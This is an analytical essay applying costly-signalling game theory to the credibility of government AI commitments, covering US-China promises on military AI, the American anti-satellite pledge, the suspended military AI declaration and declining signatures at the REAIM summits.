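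Now suppose that outsiders believe only governments that let foreign inspectors into their AI laboratories. A sincere government loses 4 from inspection, because it takes up engineers' time and may expose some commercial secrets. An insincere government loses 14, because it must either abandon the work it meant to hide or risk exposure.

| | Sincere government | Insincere government |
|---|---|---|
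| Gain if others believe it | 10 | 10 |
| Cost of signing | 1 | 1 |
| Result of signing, if that is enough to win belief | +9 | +9 |
| Cost of inspection | 4 | 14 |
| Result of accepting inspection | +6 | −4 |

Only the sincere government accepts inspection, so outsiders learn something from its acceptance. In general, a signal separates the two kinds of government if

$$k_s < G < k_i$$

where $G$ is the gain from winning others' belief, $k_s$ is what the signal costs a sincere government and $k_i$ is what it costs an insincere one. Game theorists call this outcome a separating equilibrium. When both kinds of government do the same thing, as with the signature, they call it a pooling equilibrium.

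To make a promise believable, a signal must require a larger sacrifice from an insincere government than from a sincere one. Charging every signatory the same fee would not separate the two, however large the fee. If signing brings a gain of 10, both kinds of government would pay a fee of 8, and neither would pay 12.

The condition can also fail when the stakes change. If being believed were worth 15, the insincere government would accept inspection too, and hope to hide what it could. A sincere government might refuse if its laboratories also did secret military work, because it might then lose 12 from inspection, more than it would gain. Refusing inspection is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than accepting it is of good faith.

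### Four kinds of costly signal

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways a leader can convince an opponent that he is willing to fight: tying hands and sinking costs. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021) adds instalment costs and reducible costs. The four mechanisms differ in when the government incurs the cost and whether that cost depends on what it does later.

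| | The government pays whatever it does later | The bill depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Payment now | Sunk costs | Reducible costs |
| Payment later | Instalment costs | Tying hands |

Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023), researchers at Georgetown University, applied this scheme to AI in *Decoding Intentions*.

A government ties its hands when it arranges to be penalized for breaking a promise. The penalty is usually that voters get angry and foreign governments trust it less, which scholars call audience costs. A minister creates these costs by telling parliament that no ministry will use an AI model until the model passes a published test, because journalists can later check whether the government kept its promise.

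Sunk costs are costs a government can't recover once it has paid them. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner give the example of investing heavily in facilities for testing AI. A government that didn't care about testing would rather spend the money elsewhere, so the investment is some evidence that it does care. But the investment doesn't stop the government from ignoring the test results.

Instalment costs fall due over time. Quek's example is a military base abroad, which a state must keep maintaining after it has paid to build it. In AI, a government could commit to counting the advanced chips in its data centres every year. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner also include the decision by Anthropic, an American AI developer, to hold back its chatbot Claude until a competitor had released a similar product, accepting the loss of future revenue.

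A government pays reducible costs at the start and recovers them if it behaves as it said it would. Quek gives the example of bomb shelters, which are expensive but save lives in a war, so they are worth most to a state that intends to fight. An AI example is investment in interpretable models, whose workings researchers can examine. These may be more expensive to develop, but a government recovers the expense if it later holds its developers to strict safety rules, because those developers will find it easier to comply.

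Most actions combine several kinds of signal. A national testing laboratory, for example, is a sunk cost when the government builds it and an instalment cost when it pays the staff. A minister who promises at the opening never to skip a test also ties his hands.

### When the state making the promise may become much stronger

In the separating example, both kinds of government gained equally from being believed. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine a case in which an insincere government has far more to gain than a sincere one. They imagine that the United States is about to develop AI so powerful that it could dominate every other country, and that a rival, fearing for its survival, might attack first to prevent this. The United States would then want to convince the rival that it would not use its advantage to destroy or subjugate others, a policy that Patell and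 Guest call restraint. They don't claim that AI can deliver such an advantage, but a rival's fear of it could be enough to start a war.

A state's promise can be hard to believe for two reasons. The first is that power may shift. A penalty that looks severe today may not matter to a state that has outgrown all the others, and a sum of money that seems enormous now may look trivial after AI has multiplied the size of the economy. The second is that intentions may change. Elections replace leaders, and leaders change their minds, perhaps especially when their state is close to dominating others.

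Their appendices model this as a game between two states. State A, which will gain the advantage later, is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal of size $m$, and State B then decides whether to attack at once. If B attacks, each side loses $w$ in the war. If B holds back, A gets its advantage and decides whether to use it against B. An aggressive A would gain $V$ by doing so, and a restrained A would gain nothing. B would lose $L$, which is more than $w$. The illustration here uses $w = 20$, $V = 50$ and $L = 100$, which are invented, like the numbers in the earlier examples.

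If A ties its hands, $m$ is a penalty it incurs only if it breaks its promise to B. A penalty of 50 or more makes even an aggressive A hold back, so B has no reason to attack. Both kinds of A send the signal, so B never learns which kind it faces, but it can believe the promise because neither kind gains by breaking it. The debate over the IMF's Article VIII involved the same distinction, between a treaty that screens governments and one that constrains them.

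In the basic version of the game, no penalty makes the two kinds of A behave differently. An aggressive A prefers peace now to war now, so it copies whatever a restrained A does. Patell and Guest find an exception when an aggressive A also strongly wants to avoid leaving its advantage unused, for example because B might catch up. Such an A reveals that it is aggressive only if it would rather fight at once than either wait or accept the penalty. In the example, it would have to lose at least 20 by waiting, and the penalty would have to be at least 70.

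Even then, sunk costs can't show whether A is aggressive or restrained. An aggressive A that accepts the sunk cost gains 50 from domination and avoids losing 20 in a war, so only a sunk cost above 70 would deter it. A restrained A gains only the 20 from avoiding war, so it wouldn't accept a cost that high. Instalment costs fail for the same reason. Reducible costs can work as tying hands does, if A hands over something worth at least 50 that it gets back only by leaving B alone.

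Changes of intention add a further condition. Suppose a restrained A has a probability $p$ of turning aggressive before its advantage arrives. B expects to lose $pL$ by waiting and $w$ by attacking, so it waits only if

$$p \le \frac{w}{L}$$

which is 20% in the example. Patell and Guest present this as a way for even the tying-hands solution to break down. That does not quite follow from their assumptions. A penalty larger than $V$ would stop a newly aggressive government as well as one that had been aggressive all along. It would fail only if the government's gain from domination had also grown, or if the penalty had lost its force, which is the problem of shifting power again. The 20% limit does apply where B relies on what it has learned about A's character.

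Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone would provide a penalty that large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, particularly if the United States gains by it, and foreign governments cannot do much to a state that no longer needs them. Patell and Guest therefore consider an escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable. The United States could keep a large share of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. This would avoid the question of when to return the deposit, but a dominant power might take the chips back by force. Patell and Guest acknowledge that such ideas are far from anything the American government would accept today.

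They also propose more ordinary measures, such as requiring the president to consult Congress before a first strike, appointing officials with a record of restraint, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. None would be enough alone, and some could backfire. New rules for secret AI weapons, for example, might convince a rival that such weapons were on the way.

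They are more hopeful about rivals that are unsure, as real ones are likely to be. In the example, B attacks only if it puts the risk of domination above 20%. Suppose B sees a 60% chance that AI can provide such an advantage, a 60% chance that the United States would get it first and a 70% chance that the United States would then use it. The combined risk is about 25%, so B attacks. If several weak signals lowered the last figure from 70% to 50%, the risk would fall to 18% and B would wait. The signals would not have to prove that the United States was harmless, and they might not have to last forever if B expected to catch up.

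Most AI safety promises should be easier to make believable than this one. A government that secretly released an untested model would still have to trade with the countries it had deceived, so they could punish it. But changing intentions are almost as much of a problem for these promises. The United States reversed its position on AI at the United Nations after a change of president.

### What verification adds

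Verification means that outsiders check whether a government is keeping its promise. Agreeing to it can be a signal in itself, as in the inspection example. It also gives force to penalties, because nobody can punish a breach that nobody sees. A government that weighs only material gains and losses will keep its promise if

$$qP > g$$

where $q$ is the chance that others detect a breach, $P$ is the penalty if they do and $g$ is the gain from cheating. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 25, the chance of detection has to exceed 40%. If it were only 10%, the penalty would have to be greater than 100. Better detection can therefore replace harsher punishment, which governments are often reluctant to inflict. But detection achieves little without any punishment. The IMF published the Dominican Republic's payment restrictions year after year, and they stayed.

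Verifying commitments on advanced AI means confirming that the systems a government has declared match its description and that it has no others. Patell and Guest consider both difficult. To rule out a secret system, inspectors might have to track large amounts of computing power across a whole country. Even after a model passes inspection, anyone who has its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its safety training.

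Secrecy makes it harder for governments to prove they are keeping their promises. Inspectors who learn enough to check an American model might also learn enough to help China build one, and vice versa. This makes even sincere governments more reluctant to accept inspection, and some may refuse. Technical research on ways to check a claim without revealing the model's design would reduce that reluctance. It could make a promise believable without making the consequences of cheating any worse.

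Governments have accepted intrusive inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Finke attributes to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. If he is right, governments will not open their AI laboratories until they hold a similar belief about AI, however good the inspection methods become. He also mentions proposals for states to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that each could halt the others' work. Without an arrangement like this, he expects reputation to be a great power's main reason to comply with a limit on AI.

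### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

Some promises can be checked without inspectors. Several countries have ground radars that can track the wreckage when a missile destroys a satellite. The American pledge not to destroy satellites in missile tests is therefore a good case for studying how far a promise can spread when any breach would be obvious.

In November 2021 Russia shot down one of its own old satellites. The test created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track, and the crew of the International Space Station had to take shelter. On 18 April 2022 Kamala Harris, then the American vice president, announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles launched from the Earth's surface. The United States set no conditions and did not wait for other countries to agree.

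Canada made the same pledge in May. New Zealand, Japan, Germany, Britain, South Korea, Switzerland, Australia and France followed by the end of November. The United States then took the idea to the General Assembly, which voted on 7 December to call on all states to make this commitment. The vote was 155 to 9, with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained.

Of the four kinds of signal, the United States used only tying hands when it made the pledge. It spent nothing and deposited nothing. But the promise was public and precise, and breaking it would have embarrassed the United States, which had asked every other country to make the same promise.

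Critics replied that the pledge required little of a country that had already tested its weapons. The United States had destroyed one satellite from an aircraft in 1985 and another with a missile fired from a ship in 2008. It knew its weapons worked, and the pledge allowed it to keep them, use them in a war and continue testing them without hitting anything. Russia and China objected to these omissions, and had long preferred a treaty on weapons in space. A country still developing an anti-satellite missile would give up more by making the same promise.

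The critics are right that the United States sacrificed little, but that also helps explain why other governments could believe its promise. The United States operates more satellites than any other country, so it has the most to lose from debris. A promise is believable without any sacrifice to prove it if the government making it would be worse off breaking it. Other governments should then treat the promise as a statement of that government's own interests rather than as a concession that deserves something in return.

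The criticism also does not explain why Russia, China and India stayed out. All three had destroyed satellites of their own and could have made the same promise while giving up as little. They may have expected to want more tests or disliked joining an American initiative.

When 155 states voted for the resolution, only ten had pledged not to carry out destructive anti-satellite tests. A year later about 37 had, including the 27 members of the EU, and most of them had never had an anti-satellite weapon. No state is known to have carried out a destructive test in the three years after Harris announced the American pledge, but this is weak evidence that the pledge changed anything, because such tests were already rare. Eleven years passed between the American test in 2008 and India's in 2019.

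The order of events still helped the United States, which asked other governments only for what it had already done itself and could point to nine governments that had followed it before it asked for a vote. A sponsor of an AI commitment could copy this order, but it would have trouble finding a promise whose breach would be as visible. A promise not to release untested models to the public might qualify, but a promise about how a government uses AI inside its own command posts would not.

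### Human control of nuclear weapons

The first of three American and Chinese promises concerns nuclear weapons. After Joe Biden, then the American president, met Xi Jinping in Lima in November 2024, the White House said both men wanted to keep "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. The official Chinese summary made the same point. The two countries had struggled to make progress on either nuclear arms or AI, so a shared position on both was new.

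The promise required no change from the United States, which had written the same rule into its nuclear policy in 2022. China gave no sign that it had to change anything either. Outsiders also have almost no way to check the promise, because they would have to examine the most secret systems in both countries. Asia Financial reported at the time that it was unclear whether any talks would follow, and Biden left office two months later.

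Even so, there is reason to believe the promise. Few leaders would want a machine to decide on nuclear war for them, so both sides have their own reasons to comply. Those reasons could weaken if one side feared that an attack would kill its leaders before they could respond, and the temptation to automate the decision would then be strongest in a crisis, when the promise mattered most.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

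The promises of September 2026 took months to prepare. After Donald Trump visited Beijing in May, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue on AI, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). They held the first one in September as part of their regular trade talks, Global Times reported in *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents.

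Here the written accounts from the White House and the Chinese foreign ministry nearly match. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds that they differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and said the leaders had agreed to use it, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". The difference is harmless in itself, but it means the two governments published different accounts of whether they had agreed on a term.

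After the Beijing summit in May, the American and Chinese governments both claimed to have agreed on "strategic stability". Liu (2026), of the Council on Foreign Relations, compared their statements and found that the two governments meant different things by it. The American statement listed practical deals, while the Chinese one set out a doctrine for the relationship.

Neither the United States nor China has said publicly what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each would have to tell the other. So a government that kept quiet about a dangerous failure could say it had broken no promise.

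The channel could still be useful, because even messages with nothing to back them up carry information when neither side gains by lying. If an American AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, accidentally broke into a Chinese power company's network, both governments would want to prevent a war over it. But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, asked how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The caller would need to do something that an attacker would not, such as handing over the agent's records or shutting it down at once.

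A channel also needs someone to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Regular meetings, a small instalment cost, make such refusals less likely. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the two militaries' working group on crisis communication met for the fourth time in early November, and that officers also reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air. The AI channel was not yet operating that month.

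Treasury Secretary Bessent expected the dialogue to produce an exchange of testing methods, which requires little of either side. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Exchanging methods is compatible with that position because it doesn't oblige either government to act on a bad result.

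### The Shenzhen understanding

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

Bessent's description of the agreement between Trump and Xi leaves its scope unclear. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions" and that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The first promise covers more than the other two, since a drone that selects its own target makes a military decision, but its strike may not be a major operation. "Involved" is also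 a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a new target every few seconds would meet it.

The Chinese account was more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, as reported in The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication on AI to prevent safety risks and keep it under human control. This was a proposal, not a record of an agreement, and it did not mention military decisions. Xi had used almost the same words in Washington two months earlier, as ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) shows. China has not contradicted Bessent, but it has published nothing that others could later hold it to.

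The understanding covers much more than the promise of 2024, and the incentive to break it is stronger because a military that takes humans out of its decisions can act faster than one that keeps them in. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to gain this kind of speed. Without clear limits, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on its recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

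Graded by the four kinds of signal, the three promises compare poorly with the anti-satellite pledge, which was itself a cheap one.

| Promise | Tying hands | Sunk costs | Instalment costs | Reducible costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American anti-satellite pledge, 2022 | Strong: public and precise, with a visible breach | None | None | None |
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Moderate: both governments published it, but a breach would be hidden | None | None | None |
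| Incident channel and dialogue, 2026 | Weak: both governments published it, but did not define an incident | Small: setting up the channel | Small: staff and regular meetings, if they continue | None |
| Military decisions, 2026 | Very weak: one American official described it | None | None | None |

The ranking measures only how strong the signals are, so a weak signal does not show that either government intends to break its word. Trump and Xi may both mean what Bessent described, but other governments and each country's own officers have little evidence that they do.

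The two governments could improve on this without allowing inspections. Publishing the same sentence in both languages would bind both to the same promise, and defining "major military operation" would make clear to officers what they may not do. Their military working group could discuss the promise at each meeting, which would at least show that both sides still remembered it. At greater expense, each government could invest in warning systems and communications that would survive an attack and give its leaders more time to decide. That spending would be a reducible cost, because it would be worth much less to a government that planned to let a machine make the decision.

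## When the sponsor's own conduct changes

Governments deciding whether to join a commitment look at what its sponsor did with earlier ones. Military AI is the best case for studying this. In 2023 the United States proposed a set of promises about how armed forces should use AI, and dozens of countries had endorsed them by the end of 2024. A new administration stopped the work in 2025, and the next international summit on military AI drew far fewer signatures than the one before. The American reversal probably contributed to the drop, though the evidence for this is weaker than the timing suggests.

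### How a record reaches other governments

A sponsor's record helps other governments predict whether it will keep the rule. A government that joins a testing agreement has to train staff and rewrite procedures at the start, while most of the benefits come later, from shared methods and other members' restraint. If the sponsor withdraws, those benefits shrink, but the government has already spent money on the training and new procedures.

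The sponsor's record also affects whether its request seems fair. A defence minister will find it hard to accept a limit on his forces if the sponsor's forces ignore it. He may refuse even when the rule would benefit his country, because he would have to defend an unequal bargain at home.

A change in the sponsor's conduct can also alter the political risk of signing. Signing pleases a sponsor that supports the text, but may annoy one that has turned against such texts.

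An example with invented numbers shows how the risks add up. A middle power has to spend 9 to carry out a commitment and gains 2 for every year that the sponsor keeps the process going. If it expects the process to last eight years, it gains 16 and joins. If it instead sees an even chance that a new administration will end the process after two years, its expected gain falls to 10, halfway between 16 and 4, and it still joins. If that administration would also make life harder for signatories, lowering the middle power's gain in that case from 4 to 1, the expected gain is 8.5 and it stays out.

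Each explanation predicts something different. If governments fear the sponsor's displeasure, those that depend most on the sponsor should hold back first. If they object to unfairness, they should complain about the sponsor's behaviour. If they doubt that the process will last, they should avoid commitments that need money up front but still sign ones that need none.

### The rise and suspension of the American declaration

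The State Department released the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. One provision would have kept AI out of the use of nuclear weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *US trying to get other countries to agree to eschew AI*. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) notes that no other state publicly signed that version.

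The United States then revised the text to win support. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Palayer and Bruun, 2025) reports that one of the main changes was to remove the nuclear provision, which some states thought would legitimise nuclear weapons. That provision was the part of the declaration that dealt most directly with catastrophe.

Support grew quickly after that. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris announced that 32 states had endorsed the declaration, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Wang, of the South China Morning Post, reported on 13 November that 45 countries had joined the United States. Later that month, the Pentagon's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) put the total at 47. Akin's *State Department Hosts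 Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024) gives 54 by March 2024, and Palayer and Bruun count 58 at the end of that year, but China never joined.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is more specific than most of the civilian summit declarations. Endorsing states agree to carry out ten measures, including legal reviews, rigorous testing throughout a system's life, training for the people who use it and the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. They also promise to publish "appropriate information" about what they have done, although each state decides what is appropriate.

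Steene, who helped develop the declaration, and Jenks write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that the United States presented it as the "beginning of a process". In March 2024 the State Department hosted 161 participants from 60 countries, who planned three working groups: one on testing and safeguards, one on training and documentation, and one on legal review and oversight by senior officials. Austria, Bahrain, Canada and Portugal agreed to co-chair them with the United States. Other governments were now committing officials' time to an American project that they expected to continue.

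The US effort stopped when the administration changed, according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (July 2026) described the United States as having suspended its efforts, which is less than withdrawing. The text still exists and any endorsing state can keep carrying out the ten measures, but the United States no longer convenes the meetings.

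American military policy has changed too. In January 2026, the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, released a strategy that mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and sets "any lawful use" as the limit on how forces may use AI. The declaration requires testing, training and oversight as well as lawful use. Hiebert, in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promising "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". This gives other governments a reason to wonder whether American forces now test their systems less, though it doesn't prove that they do.

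In December 2024 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI, which passed by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea against. It reversed its position in October 2025, voting in committee against a follow-up resolution from the same sponsors, the Netherlands and South Korea. It also did not attend the talks that the follow-up resolution set up, which were held in Geneva in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that attendees largely agreed on the value of further consultations, but on little else.

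### Counting signatures at three summits

The Netherlands started a separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain, or REAIM. The first took place in The Hague in February 2023, the second in Seoul in September 2024 and the third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Each ended with a non-binding text.

| Summit | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
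| The Hague, 2023 | Between 50 and about 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | About 60 on the day, later 63 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 35 on the day, later 40, then 45 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

Published counts differ mostly because states kept joining after each summit closed. For Seoul, TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others* gives the total on the day, and Palayer and Bruun give the later total. For The Hague, *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a research school in Singapore, gives more than 50, while Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* gives about 60. The lower figure may be an earlier count.

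Sources also disagree about whether China endorsed the first of the two earlier texts. Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report, says China endorsed neither, but RSIS says it endorsed the first. RSIS is right, because Reuters itself named China among the signatories when it covered the summit in The Hague.

ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026) lists the 35 states that had signed by the close of the A Coruña summit. RSIS counted 40 three weeks later. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including eleven that joined after the summit, among them Australia, Japan and Kenya. Costa Rica is on ABC Color's list but not the ministry's. It may have withdrawn, or one of the lists may be wrong.

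Support clearly declined between Seoul and A Coruña, but by less than most commentary suggests. The usual comparison is between the 35 states that signed on the day in A Coruña and the 60 or so in Seoul, a fall of about 40%. Later totals were 45 for A Coruña and 63 for Seoul, a fall of about 29%. The share of attending states that signed on the day also fell, from roughly two-thirds in Seoul to 41% in A Coruña.

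### Why fewer states signed in A Coruña

The most direct evidence comes from several attendees and delegates, who told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitate to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions the fear in early 2026 that the United States might annex Greenland. Horowitz and Kahn explain that governments unsure how they will stand with the United States next year are reluctant to sign principles it might oppose. Horowitz worked on military AI policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, so he knows the process well and may also regret its end.

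The strain between the United States and Europe was probably not the main cause, because European governments would then have been the ones to hold back, and on the whole they didn't. Twenty-eight of the 45 states on Spain's list are European. Japan and Australia, which also depend on American protection, signed after the United States declined.

A smaller group fits the explanation better. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project for a UN research institute, reports that all EU members had endorsed the American declaration. Five of them are missing from Spain's list: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Slovakia. The first four border Russia and rely heavily on American forces, so they have more to lose than most by annoying the United States. But they also have unusually strong reasons to avoid limits on their weapons, and all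 four gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the land mine treaty. Finland was leaving that treaty too, yet it signed in A Coruña on the first day. Some of the five may not have attended.

The text's wording is another possible cause. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. The signatories accepted 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and information-sharing about national oversight "where consistent with national security". But dozens of states had already promised testing, training and published information in the American declaration. Officials had described the Seoul text as more action-oriented than its predecessor, and support did not fall then. Concrete wording may have put off states that had never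 endorsed the American declaration, but it is a poor explanation for the others.

The A Coruña text was weaker than the Seoul text on nuclear weapons. The Seoul signatories had affirmed human control over the use of these weapons, which according to Just Security was China's main reason for refusing to join. RSIS notes that the A Coruña text leaves out an expert commission's recommendation on the subject, but China still did not sign. Its objection cannot have been only to the principle of human control, since Xi accepted that principle in his meeting with Biden two months after Seoul.

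RSIS also blames delay, because Spain had planned the summit for the second half of 2025. The delay might have slowed momentum, but a few months rarely make a government reverse its position, and the delay mattered mainly because relations with the United States worsened in the meantime. The absence of both great powers is hard to separate from the change in the American position. China had already stayed out of the Seoul text, which 63 states signed anyway, but the United States' absence was new in 2026.

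Military AI has also become more useful. Just Security observes that strong militaries have seen it succeed on the battlefield and are wary of limits. At the summit, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, spoke of a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want restrictions but fear falling behind their adversaries. These pressures would have reduced support whoever was in the White House.

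The delegates' account shows that the American reversal kept some governments from signing, although nobody knows how many. The process has survived, and Kenya will host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027.

### Research on hypocrisy

Finnemore (2009), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, asked why the United States often failed to get its way even when no rival came close to it in power. She argues that a dominant state can lead more easily when others accept its power as legitimate, so it promotes general rules to win that acceptance. Others can then hold it to those rules, and it loses some of their acceptance when it breaks them. She allows for some inconsistency, because a state's principles sometimes conflict and paying lip service to a rule at least leaves the rule in place. Her argument is theoretical, so she doesn't estimate how much support a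 state loses through hypocrisy.

In *The End of Hypocrisy*, Farrell and Finnemore (2013) applied the idea to Edward Snowden's leaks about American surveillance. They argued that the United States had long benefited from allies' willingness to overlook the gap between its words and conduct, and that leaks made the gap harder to overlook. American officials had been pressing China over hacking, for example, when the leaks revealed the scale of their own. In this case partners did react. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, put off a state visit to Washington, and Brazil and Germany sponsored a General Assembly resolution on digital privacy, which passed by consensus in December 2013.

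Farrell and Finnemore thought the United States would have to either act more in line with its rhetoric or tone the rhetoric down. On military AI, the Trump administration has toned it down. It no longer asks others to accept limits it rejects for itself, so the charge of hypocrisy is much weaker. A government deciding whether to sign has less reason to complain of unfairness than it might have had, but more reason to worry about displeasing the United States.

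Survey experiments can measure reactions more precisely, though they test members of the public. In *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, Chow and Levin (2024) showed Americans their own government's criticism of a foreign government. Some also saw a reply accusing the United States of similar acts. The reply reduced support for the American position and for punishing the other country. The effect was larger when the American misdeed was recent and similar. Which country replied made little difference, so an accusation of hypocrisy can be effective even from a government with a bad record.

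*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan et al., 2017) argues that people judge hypocrites harshly because hypocrites' condemnation of others falsely implies that they behave well themselves. When participants read about a hypocrite who admitted to sometimes doing what they condemned, most of the extra blame disappeared. If governments react as individuals do, a sponsor that admits its own failures could lose less support than one that hides them, but nobody has shown that governments react this way.

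Other evidence suggests that broken promises do limited damage. *Commitment failures are unlikely to undermine public support for the Paris agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) reports experiments that told participants in the United States and China about other countries' failure to meet their climate commitments. This information had little effect on support for their own country's participation. Climate policy has local benefits, such as cleaner air, that military restraint lacks, so people may be less forgiving when a rival breaks a promise about weapons.

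### Research on reneging and withdrawal

*The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler, 2008) examined the historical record of military alliances and found that leaders with a history of violating them were less likely to form new ones. Gibler attached the reputation to the leader rather than the country. This may help a new American president who wants to revive the declaration, since other governments might not blame the new president for the suspension. They could still worry that a later president would suspend it again.

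For *Hello, Goodbye* (2019), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected data on 493 international organisations since 1945 and found about 200 cases in which a state withdrew. States tended to leave when their preferences had diverged from other members' and when other states had already left. Nationalism at home was not the main reason. In *Exit from International Organizations* (2025), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas argue that governments often use withdrawal to bargain for changes, and that withdrawing can damage a government's reputation and make others less willing to cooperate with it.

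This research has two limits when applied to AI. A state that leaves because it disagrees with the other members would probably have cooperated less with them anyway, so some of the apparent harm from leaving is a selection effect. The American declaration also has no membership to give up, so a government can let it lapse without announcing it, which makes the loss of reputation smaller and harder to measure.

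### Can a powerful state lead anyway?

Many sponsors have succeeded without following their own rules. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain promoted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 while keeping their nuclear weapons, and nearly every state has joined it. The United States has never ratified the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, yet its navy regularly uses the convention's rules to challenge other countries' maritime claims. Similarly, the military AI declaration grew to 58 endorsements while the United States resisted the full ban on autonomous weapons that many other governments wanted. A sponsor with enough to offer can apparently win support despite some inconsistency in its own conduct.

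States without nuclear weapons could accept the non-proliferation treaty's unequal rules because they knew the terms in advance and still gained from them. The negotiators wrote the inequality into the text and, in return, offered these states access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many also wanted the treaty because it would help keep their neighbours from getting the bomb.

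In all of these examples, the sponsor also still wanted the rule. A state can make up for its inconsistency by using its power to support the rule, either rewarding members or pressing states that haven't joined. The United States has stopped doing this for military AI and has used its influence at the UN in the opposite direction. In 2026 it opposed putting emerging technologies on the agenda of the UN Disarmament Commission. Because the commission works by consensus, this opposition meant it could meet only informally.

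American opposition has been less effective in bodies that decide by majority vote. The General Assembly adopted the military AI resolution in December 2025 even though the United States voted against it. Voting for three days of talks in Geneva required little of governments, whereas endorsing the A Coruña text meant accepting principles for their own forces.

### Four sponsors judged by the same standard

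The United States is only one of the sponsors whose conduct has moved away from what it once asked of others.

| Sponsor | What it has asked of others | Its own conduct | Evidence that partners reacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Responsible use of military AI, until 2025 | Suspended its declaration and opposes global rules | Delegates' accounts from A Coruña; a press report on Britain |
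| EU | Compliance with the AI Act to sell in its market | Postponed duties for high-risk uses | Mostly asserted |
| Britain | Attention to frontier risk | No law on frontier AI | Mostly asserted |
| China | Human control, and a larger role for the UN | Strict rules on public AI services, and rapid military development | None clear |

The American government has explained its opposition publicly. In October 2025 it told the UN that the military AI resolution could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". It also argued that letting the UN decide the future of AI would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. According to Grantland and colleagues, the government complained in its July 2025 AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations or cultural agendas at odds with American values. Trump told the UN in September 2026 that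 the United States was well ahead of China and everyone else in AI and intended to stay there, according to CNews.

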